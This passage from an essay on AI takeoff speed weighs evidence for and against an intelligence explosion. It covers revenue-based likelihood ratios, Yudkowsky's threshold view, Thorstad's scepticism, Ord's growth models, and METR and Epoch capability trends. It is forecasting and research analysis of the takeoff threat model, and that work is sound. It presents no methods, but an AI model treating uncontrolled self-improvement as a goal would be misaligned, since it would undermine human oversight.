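Christiano also expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years of 2023, or sooner, and it did. According to *The AI Landscape* (2026), Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and then to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. But a believer in fast takeoff could have made the same forecast by extending the same trend, so this success doesn't add to the ratio.

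### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes did not accept that his view predicted anything about revenue. He compared it to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be silly to claim that the law implicitly predicts a half-life somewhere between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, with equal probability for each tenfold range, and then to count the measured value of about twelve years against the law. A physicist would predict the half-life from other knowledge about nuclei. Similarly, Byrnes would predict AI revenue from what current systems can do and the size of the relevant markets, not from his belief in fast takeoff.

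He could say this because he defined fast takeoff as less than two years between when it is widely known how AGI algorithms work and the singularity. He also thought that large language models, the systems now earning the money, were not early versions of AGI. Language models could therefore earn any amount without affecting his claim about those two years.

Christiano replied that this no longer describes a fast takeoff in the sense that matters. If systems that aren't AGI transform the world before AGI exists, a slow takeoff will already be under way, and he would care much less about when AGI by Byrnes's definition arrives. Anyone making a claim about takeoff speed is therefore also predicting that earlier systems won't transform the world first.

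I think both are right about their own definitions. Byrnes's two-year claim applies only once a condition is met, and he thinks it hasn't been, so we can't test the claim with revenue. But people who worry about fast takeoff usually also mean that it would catch the world unprepared, which puts a limit on what AI can do beforehand. Byrnes is right that this limit doesn't imply that the probability should be spread evenly below it. Christiano adds the assumption of an even spread, and the ratio of 3.2 counts against fast takeoff combined with that assumption.

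Christiano saw one realistic way to believe in fast takeoff without predicting anything about current systems, which is to expect AGI so soon that other AI has no time to grow large. This view depends on when AGI arrives, so it weakens as the expected date approaches and AI revenue keeps rising.

### Moving all the probability to the end

Someone who expects fast takeoff can also spread the probability differently. Byrnes argued that AI was always going to earn more than $1 billion a year, because the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion and people had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s. If so, forecasters who expect fast takeoff should never have put any probability below $1 billion. Spreading it evenly from $1 billion to $10 trillion gives a ratio of 2.1 at today's revenue. Christiano disagreed that so much had been obvious, since he did not think people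 could have known in advance that a system trained to imitate human text could handle customer support or help software engineers write code.

The extreme case, which Christiano himself mentioned, puts all the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The table compares it with his original range and a longer one ending at $100 trillion. Each figure is the likelihood ratio in favour of slow takeoff if revenue reaches the corresponding level without a takeoff.

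| AI revenue a year | $10 million to $10 trillion | $10 million to $100 trillion | $1 trillion to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| $131 billion (late 2026) | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| $5 trillion | 20 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| $10 trillion | Refutes this version | 7 | Refutes this version |

If all the probability lies above $1 trillion, today's revenue is no evidence against fast takeoff. The likelihood ratio stays at 1 until revenue is more than seven times today's level, then rises steeply. Christiano asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but forbid one of $10 trillion. Byrnes suggested that AI short of AGI might level off at about the impact of the internet or the car. He expected language models to mainly assist smart people rather than replace them, though he said he could easily be wrong.

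Someone who moves all of their probability above $1 trillion in AI revenue is predicting that revenue will roughly double three more times before takeoff begins, so they can't also warn that takeoff might begin next month. Anyone who thought takeoff might begin at $1 billion or $10 billion also has to give up the probability they placed there. If that was 10%, the ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which is only slightly above 1.

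Even $10 trillion wouldn't strictly settle the matter. Christiano conceded that by his usual definition, slow takeoff is "not technically falsified" until AI reaches about $100 trillion a year, and he offered to extend the fast view's range to match. His definition requires world output to double over four years before it doubles in one. World output was $118 trillion last year, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so AI would have to add roughly that much to complete the first doubling. Until then, a one-year doubling could still come first and prove the fast view right. Christiano thought that at $10 trillion fast takeoff would already be much less plausible and the world would be considerably better prepared. With the range extended to $100 trillion, however, the ratio at $10 trillion is only 7.

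### Why fast takeoff keeps losing support

In all three columns, the ratio either stays the same or moves towards slow takeoff, so the fast view can't gain anything from this test. This may seem unfair. Christiano answers with an example in which Alice thinks the world will end at time 1 and Bob thinks it will end at a random time between 0 and 1. Bob can only lose support while the world survives, and the ratio in Alice's favour is 2 at time 0.5 and 10 at time 0.9.

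This is fair to Bob because, if he is right, there is a 50% chance that the world will end in the first half of the period, which would refute Alice completely. That chance offsets his steady losses while the world survives. A fast takeoff at today's revenue would likewise be very strong evidence against the slow view, although there might be little time left to use it.

The fast view could also gain support earlier if gradualists made a dated prediction and it failed. Christiano's calculation assumes that gradualists are certain revenue will pass every level, but it includes no dates. Suppose a gradualist gives an 80% chance that AI revenue will pass $1 trillion by the end of 2029, and a believer in fast takeoff gives 40%. If revenue falls short, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.20 = 3 in favour of fast takeoff, which would nearly cancel the 3.2 from today's revenue. The sceptics' view would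 gain support too, because many of them expect a long stall. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's revenue has been roughly flat since September, but three months at one company is far too little to count as such a stall.

Rising revenue also tests the sceptics' view. Christiano thought that the rapid growth in revenue and investment up to 2023 was almost certain if large neural networks were going to transform the economy, and had perhaps a 25% chance if they were not, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. He said that his own probability that scaling up these networks would soon lead to transformation had risen from 25% to 50%, a somewhat smaller update that multiplies the odds by 3.

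### Yudkowsky on the middle period

Yudkowsky has a more general reason for not predicting what happens before takeoff. He thinks that intelligence has a threshold, and that we can learn little from an AI's impact below it about what will happen above it. In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano kept asking how AI would look different from other technologies before the end. Yudkowsky said this was like asking someone to predict humanity's effect on global warming from the impact of *Homo erectus*, an early human species. Its effect on the climate was negligible, and no study of that effect would have revealed that its relatives would one day burn coal.

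Yudkowsky made the same point with other examples. Someone with 95% of the technology needed to build an artificial bacterium doesn't get even 10% of the impact, because the incomplete bacterium can't reproduce. In his discussion with Christiano earlier that month (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he pointed out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. There was a nearly critical nuclear pile only an hour before the first critical one.

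These examples show that a smooth process can have a sudden result, but they don't show that AI has such a threshold, or that AI below it will have little impact. Christiano argued that we can measure how well AI makes further AI progress without human help, and that he expected this ability to improve continuously. He asked why an AI civilisation left on its own would make almost no progress and then suddenly make a great deal. Yudkowsky answered with the *Homo erectus* comparison. Just before that, he had said that a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, may type faster than a person but is less useful in fundamental ways than a human civilisation, because it is less complete and less self-contained.

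Yudkowsky also said that GPT-3 had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that can handle 99% of situations on the road, which he considered almost worthless economically. If this were true of incomplete AI in general, AI that still needs human supervision would earn very little during the middle period. It now earns well over $100 billion a year, which is evidence against that generalization. Yudkowsky could answer that this is only about a tenth of a percent of world output, and that his main prediction was about the growth of the whole economy. But he used the car comparison to explain why that growth would stay normal, and the explanation now looks weaker.

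When pressed further, Yudkowsky said that the future is often unpredictable and that he was only expressing his ignorance. The final stage might or might not begin in 2022. His one guess was that a model of GPT-3's size could in principle translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, once somebody worked out how to train it. Christiano didn't find this surprising either, so the ratio was close to 1.

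Ignorance is a legitimate reason not to make a forecast. But someone who says that anything could happen must spread probability over many outcomes, and will score worse than a rival who gave more probability to the one that occurs. Yudkowsky can avoid this only by declining to be scored on the middle period, and then he can't claim credit for it either. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky nevertheless counted AlphaGo in his favour.

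The argument about AlphaGo did produce a testable difference. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength, and that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra computing power and flaws in the ratings, he lowered his best guess to about ten years, which just meets the previous section's standard for a jump. Christiano attributed the jump to how little money and effort had gone into Go. He expects large jumps to become much rarer as a technology becomes important and more people work on it.

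If a capability that AI companies already spend billions on suddenly jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view before any takeoff. In 2016, he suggested that the next warning sign might be such a jump in computer programming. AI has since improved enormously at programming, but time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which looks much more like a steep trend than a single leap.

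### Sixty years without an explosion

Some sceptics think the lack of an intelligence explosion so far is already strong evidence against one. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, points out that sixty years after Good's 1965 paper there were "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. No system had kept improving itself without human help, attempts to build one had levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers had designed every major new architecture. El Louadi concludes that people should become more sceptical.

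The lack of an explosion so far is evidence against a forecast if the forecast gave us reason to expect one by now. If someone in 1965 was sure that an explosion would come within a century and thought each year equally likely, they gave a 40% chance to seeing none by 2025. A sceptic who was sure there would be none gave that outcome a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio against the forecast is 1/0.4, or 2.5. If someone else predicted only that an explosion would follow once machines surpassed people at designing machines, the ratio is about 1 for nearly all of those sixty years, because no computer came close to doing so and both they and the sceptic would have expected nothing to happen. Good's twentieth-century date was wrong, but his argument for an explosion is a conditional of this kind, so the decades without one are very little evidence against it.

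The evidence that matters comes from the last few years, when AI has been able to do some of the work of AI research. El Louadi also looks at these years and rejects the defence that AI hasn't reached the threshold yet, arguing that scaling laws are smooth. These laws relate the computing power used in training to a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. In his graph, the loss falls steadily from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration.

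However, El Louadi calculated the loss in this graph from the growth in computing power, using a scaling law, rather than measuring it. The calculation would have given a smooth line even if AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, so the graph can't be evidence that this didn't happen. A smooth fall in loss also wouldn't rule out a threshold in what AI can usefully do, as Yudkowsky's examples show.

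El Louadi's other graph shows research spending rising from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The rising spending is a problem for the claim that AI progress already sustains itself. The falling gains are much less informative, because scores can't exceed 100% and gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit.

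The argument also depends on the meaning of "recursive self-improvement," which El Louadi lists as unobserved. If it means AI helping to develop better AI, it was common by late 2026, when OpenAI's agents were supplying about three quarters of its researchers' recorded workdays. El Louadi's claim is much stronger if the term means progress that keeps accelerating without more people or computing power, which is what Good's argument requires.

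### Thorstad and the burden of proof

Thorstad's scepticism relies less on the passage of time. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that the intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, and that its defenders haven't provided the extraordinary evidence it requires. He argues against a strong version of the claim, in which AI's general intelligence keeps growing at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude beyond ours.

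He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead. Good ideas get harder to find. In medicine, for example, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Chips run into physical limits. Exponential increases in computing power have generally brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction.

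Thorstad applies this to Bostrom's model, in which the growth of intelligence equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard further improvement is. If the AI does the designing, the effort may grow in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. The result then depends entirely on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, and growth is exponential.
- If it falls as 1/*I*, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², and intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time.
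- If it rises in proportion to *I*, d*I*/d*t* = *k*, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year.

Bostrom argues for falling recalcitrance by supposing that AI's capacity has doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, in line with better software and Moore's law, by which the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since the research needed to keep up Moore's law increased eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He makes a similar objection to Chalmers, who defends the proportionality thesis by comparing what Alan Turing designed with what an average person could. One favourable case from the early days of computing can't show that returns will stay high. Thorstad's best example of this mistake is a 1960 model of world population that extended accelerating growth and predicted an infinite population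 by 2026.

These are good objections to Bostrom and Chalmers, but they don't show that an explosion is unlikely. The eighteenfold increase in research effort was spread over about 21.5 doublings of chip capacity in those 43 years, so each doubling required only about 14% more effort than the one before (1.14 to the power 21.5 is about 17). If AI did the research, and doubling the capacity of its chips increased its research output by more than 14%, the doublings would come faster and faster until something else limited them. Ideas did get harder to find, but whether they did so fast enough to stop this feedback depends on how much extra research the extra computing power produces.

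AI progress could also speed up a lot despite bottlenecks. Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. That would prevent unlimited growth, but AI progress ten times faster than today's would still be a dramatic change. Growth could be well below Thorstad's several orders of magnitude and still count as a fast takeoff.

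The burden of proof is easier to discuss as a number. Thorstad doesn't give one, but if the prior probability of an intelligence explosion is 1% (odds of 1 to 99), one observation with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises it to about 4%. Three such observations raise it to 39%, and four raise it to 72%, provided they are independent. Extraordinary evidence can therefore consist of several ordinary pieces. Someone who starts at one in three needs only one such observation to think an explosion more likely than not. Much of the disagreement between Thorstad and believers in an explosion is about the prior, and a sceptic who won't name one can always say that the evidence isn't extraordinary enough.

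Thorstad invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had. METR's time horizons are now a reasonable candidate, since they kept doubling for six years. They only partly meet his demand, because task length isn't the same as intelligence, and because AI companies were spending far more on computing power throughout those years. An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating without such increases in spending.

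## How to read acceleration from capability measures

If AI systems design better and better AI systems, their capability should rise at an increasing rate. We can check for this by plotting a measure of capability over time and seeing whether the curve gets steeper. However, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that no finite stretch of the curve can confirm an explosion or rule one out unless we already know what kind of equation the curve follows.

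### The growth equation

Recent models of AI that improves AI often start from this equation:

> d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

Here *A* is AI's capability, d*A*/d*t* is its rate of improvement, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *r* is an elasticity, which means that when capability rises by 1%, the rate of improvement rises by about *r*%. The three versions of Bostrom's model have *r* equal to 1, 2 and 0. More generally:

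- If *r* is below 1, capability grows more slowly than an exponential. With *r* = ½, for example, it grows with the square of time.
- If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, at the same percentage every year.
- If *r* is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. They expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail before that date, perhaps after capability has grown by many orders of magnitude.

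The three cases look alike at first. The table shows capability that starts at 1, with *k* set to 1 per year.

| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

After three months, the explosive path is only about 3% above the slowest one, and few measures of AI are accurate enough to show the difference.

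Economists' models suggest what might determine *r*. In the one that Ord describes, the rate of improvement is proportional to *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β), where *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research and *A* is its efficiency, then *L* is *A* times the computing power. If computing power is constant, this gives *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore explosive if λ is greater than β, because the extra AI labour then more than offsets the increasing difficulty of the research. This condition is the premise missing from Good's argument. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since the AI needs less computing power to run but does not become more intelligent.

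The sharp border at *r* = 1 also depends on the form of the equation. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A* instead, the percentage growth rate is log *A*, which rises without limit, so capability eventually overtakes every exponential. If time is in years and the logarithm is natural, going from 10 to 100 takes 0.69 years, and the next three tenfold increases take 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years. These times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, so capability never reaches infinity. If d*A*/d*t* = *A*², each tenfold increase takes a tenth as long as the one before, and going from 10 to infinity takes 0.1 years.

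Ord thinks *A* log *A* growth is possible if, for instance, *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from each other. But small changes would bring the singularity back, such as squaring the logarithm or replacing *A* log *A* with *A* to the power 1.001.

### Monthly growth of 10%, 20% and 30%

In Ord's example of how growth data could mislead, an important measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, which is finite at every date. But anyone who assumed the standard equation would conclude from the same data that *r* was above 1 and that a singularity was coming.

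Suppose an analyst estimated *r* from each pair of successive months. The first pair would give 8.3, the second 3.2 and the third 2.1, and by the end of the year the estimate would fall to 1.1. Every estimate is above 1, but there is no singularity because *r* keeps falling towards 1. An estimate below 1 can mislead in the opposite way, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth now. Ord therefore counts a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He also suggests looking at how the elasticity is changing.

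This growth would be fast even without a singularity, so evidence against a singularity isn't evidence against a fast takeoff. At those rates, the measure would be about 310 times as high after a year. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous even if the curve kept its shape and AI moved along it ten times faster, since every year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

### Generation time

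The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to be finished, at least in part, before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. He compares the cycle to the feedback that makes a microphone howl when it picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. The steps in AI development may last months or years.

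If the generation time never falls below some minimum, capability can't reach infinity in finite time, because only a limited number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. To reach infinity, the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. For example, if the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take two years. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit.

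The size of each gain matters much less. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if the generation times have a finite total and the gains don't. He describes one loop in which the generation time shrinks as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of the round, and each round multiplies capability by 2 to the power *A*. Capability soon becomes enormous but never reaches infinity. It does reach infinity in a second loop, where the generation time shrinks as 1/*n*^1.01, even though each round adds only 1/*n*.

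Chalmers described a speed explosion in which speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on. Speed reaches infinity after four years only if the doublings can keep getting shorter. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed is only 32 times its starting level after four years and then grows sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

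Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. Designing a successor to today's best chip-making machines can take decades, and developing a better way to train models takes months. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but that software contributes so little to making AI better at research that the gains would soon run out. He sketches a plausible path in which growth starts at the exponential rate set by human researchers, speeds up as AI shortens the loop, settles at a much faster exponential rate, and then levels off.

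Generation time, the length of each round, is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. Suppose every round takes six months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from six months to three, then one and a half, even though each round still takes six months. A falling doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but it doesn't show that a singularity is coming. To judge that, forecasters would need the generation times, and Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report them.

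### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

Whether progress is accelerating can also depend on the units. Chess players' Elo ratings are based on the logarithm of their odds of winning, and every 400 points multiply those odds by ten. If a program gains 200 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent more than triple every year. Ord concludes that progress in computer chess may be linear or exponential, and that it is unclear which description is better.

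One of Thorstad's arguments against an intelligence explosion is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But the same gains are exponential when measured as odds of winning, which weakens the argument. Thorstad would need to show that ratings are the more natural measure of intelligence, and his opponents would need to show that odds are.

To say that AI is improving exponentially or stalling, we need a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

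If Lewis is right, nobody can say without qualification that AI capability is accelerating. Forecasters can still make a testable prediction that a named index will rise by a stated amount. Ord also finds that many changes of scale don't affect whether there is a singularity. Taking a quantity's logarithm can change whether growth is faster than exponential, but if the quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

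They agree only because both can rise without limit, which isn't true of every measure. Engineers often measure the average time a machine runs before it fails. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable, this time becomes infinite, but the percentage of jobs it completes correctly rises only to 100%. Ord says that METR's time horizon behaves similarly. Suppose an AI has a 4% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, and this chance falls by one percentage point a year. The length of task it completes half the time goes from 17 hours to 23, 34, 69 and then infinity, which looks like explosive growth even though the AI has only stopped making one kind of mistake.

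An infinite time horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR tests, however long they are. An AI with an infinite horizon could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another AI might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Ord also doubts that longer horizons alone would make the feedback loop much faster, because they measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, not how quickly it works.

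### METR's time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave AI systems the same tasks. For each AI, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the AI's chance of success on a task to the time people needed for it. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. This was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5.

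METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work unattended. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. The human times come from people who were new to the task, so an experienced employee would often be faster.

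The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and has since grown faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. In March 2025, METR found that a single exponential fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the curve that leads to a singularity. The faster doubling doesn't by itself support the hyperbola, because growth can speed up once and still be exponential afterward.

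By 2026, METR was running out of difficult tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, the latest models already failed at relatively few of them. In May, METR added results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The proposal to halt AI development at a time horizon of two months sets the threshold at roughly 330 hours of full-time work, about twenty times the longest horizon that METR could reliably measure with those tasks.

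In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI is weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

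In a blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the times humans take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error that large would move the date on which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months, but wouldn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out a bias that does affect the doubling time. Such a bias would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to faster people, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest.

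Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asks whether multiplying a task's length by the same factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks, Fithian finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily at most other lengths. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an AI's underlying ability improved steadily, its horizon would grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and then more slowly. The trend in horizons has become steeper instead, so if Fithian is right, the trend may understate how much progress on these tasks has accelerated.

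### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more than software tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, which lets it compare models that never took the same tests. Because the benchmarks range from easy to hard, they can distinguish among both weak and strong models, and the index can keep rising after AI has mastered any single test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150.

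Among models that don't reason at length before answering, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The pace clearly increased, but an intelligence explosion would require it to keep increasing. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the scores of the 13 models that set a new record stayed close to a straight line.

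A straight line on this index may represent exponential growth, as it can with Elo ratings. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a companion index for mathematics, scaled to be comparable with the ECI, in which a model's score determines the logarithm of its odds of answering a question correctly. On such a scale, a gain of the same number of points each year multiplies the odds by the same factor each year.

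For the same study, Epoch AI tested eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of AI progress. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, used it to predict the next six months, then moved forward one data point and repeated the test. Progress had accelerated on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. A pair of straight lines described these three best, with one line for models without reasoning and a steeper one for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast.

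Several other accelerating curves fit the data almost as well, so Epoch AI could not tell which kind of growth was happening. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

### Could anyone detect a doubling of the pace?

Suppose the ECI's pace doubled from 14 points a year to 28. The gap between the best score and the old trend would grow by about 1.2 points a month, reaching 7 points after six months. The 13 record-setting models typically lie about 1.2 points from the old trend. Judging by this scatter alone, the change would be hard to see after one month and obvious after six.

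However, the scores and the slope of the trend are also uncertain. Epoch AI combines these errors with the scatter to calculate a range that should contain the next record 90% of the time. For mid-November 2026, the trend is 168.0 and the range is 164.5 to 174.05. A typical record would rise above this range about five months after the pace doubled, or more than a year after it rose by half.

Two records set since June allow a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in September, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, also gives 174 for the frontier. The table compares both scores with the old trend and with a pace that doubled on 9 June, the date of the last record in Epoch's calculation.

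| Date | Old trend | Pace doubled in June | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 168.5 | 169 |
| 9 November 2026 | 167.9 | 173.7 | 174 |

The doubled pace fits very well, but a single jump of 5 points over the summer, followed by the old pace, would have given 170.3 and 172.9, both within about 1.3 points of the actual scores. More records will separate these explanations, because the gap from the old trend will keep growing only if the pace has changed. Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar ambiguity in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where Anthropic's public models could be read as a single step up, and only its unreleased models make a lasting acceleration clear.

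The strength of the evidence depends on which errors are counted. Treating Epoch's range as a bell curve makes the score of 174 about four times as probable under the doubled pace as under the old trend. Counting only the scatter of 1.2 points would raise that ratio to well over a thousand, which is far too confident. The ratio of four supports only a faster pace. Gradualists also expect AI progress to speed up, so the ratio is weak evidence about whether takeoff will be fast.

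### Other reasons for a steeper curve

AI can improve faster without improving itself if companies put more resources into it. Globaia reports that computing power grows fivefold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Together, these have the same effect as increasing computing power thirtyfold a year. If the ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of this total, doubling its pace would require a 900-fold increase each year. Companies could expand computing power 150-fold instead of fivefold, or improve software 180-fold instead of sixfold. The ECI would rise at the same rate in both cases, but only the software gains could come from AI research without extra hardware. The researcher Burtsev likewise finds that fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI progress to amplify itself.

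Higher spending can also pay for a new method that gives only a one-time gain. Reasoning models arrived alongside increases in both the computing power used for each answer and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Epoch AI can't fully separate the effects of these changes. Once companies have applied such a method widely, it may contribute less to the pace of improvement.

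Saturated benchmarks instead make progress seem to slow, as the MMLU scores in El Louadi's graph did, so newer benchmarks have overturned some earlier claims of a plateau. More frequent releases can also distort the curve, because they put more points on it in the same period. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in a value for every day between releases, and its main findings held.

Training towards the test is harder to correct for. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other work may have sped up less. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts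 in AI are Wrong*, uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes in their everyday research are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

To test whether AI is becoming better at research in general, forecasters can track its progress on two sets of tasks, one that a computer can grade and one that needs expert judges. If it is, progress should speed up on both. If progress speeds up only on the computer-graded tasks, the more likely explanation is that companies are training AI on tasks that resemble the tests.

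Neither comparison shows how much of the progress is due to AI. To find out, researchers need to estimate how long the same improvement would have taken without AI's help. This estimate would also avoid the problem of scale, because if AI's help halves the time needed to get from one level to another, it has doubled the speed of progress, whatever units the levels are in.

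## How to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. If AI lets every researcher at a company work twice as fast, the company may improve its models twice as fast, but that pace stays constant unless the better models speed up the research again. An explosion requires each improvement to speed up research enough that the next one comes sooner.

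Cunningham and colleagues test for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs such as staff and computing power stopped growing.

### The three-elasticity test

The test multiplies three elasticities:

- The return to research effort is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when researchers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Research effort includes the work of people, the work of AI, and the computing power used for experiments.
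- The effect of capability on research effort is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable.
- The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

Suppose researchers raise algorithmic efficiency by 1%. This makes AI more capable, which adds to research effort and so raises efficiency again. This second gain, in percent, equals the product of the elasticities of these three steps. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1, but if it is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last and progress slows unless outside inputs grow.

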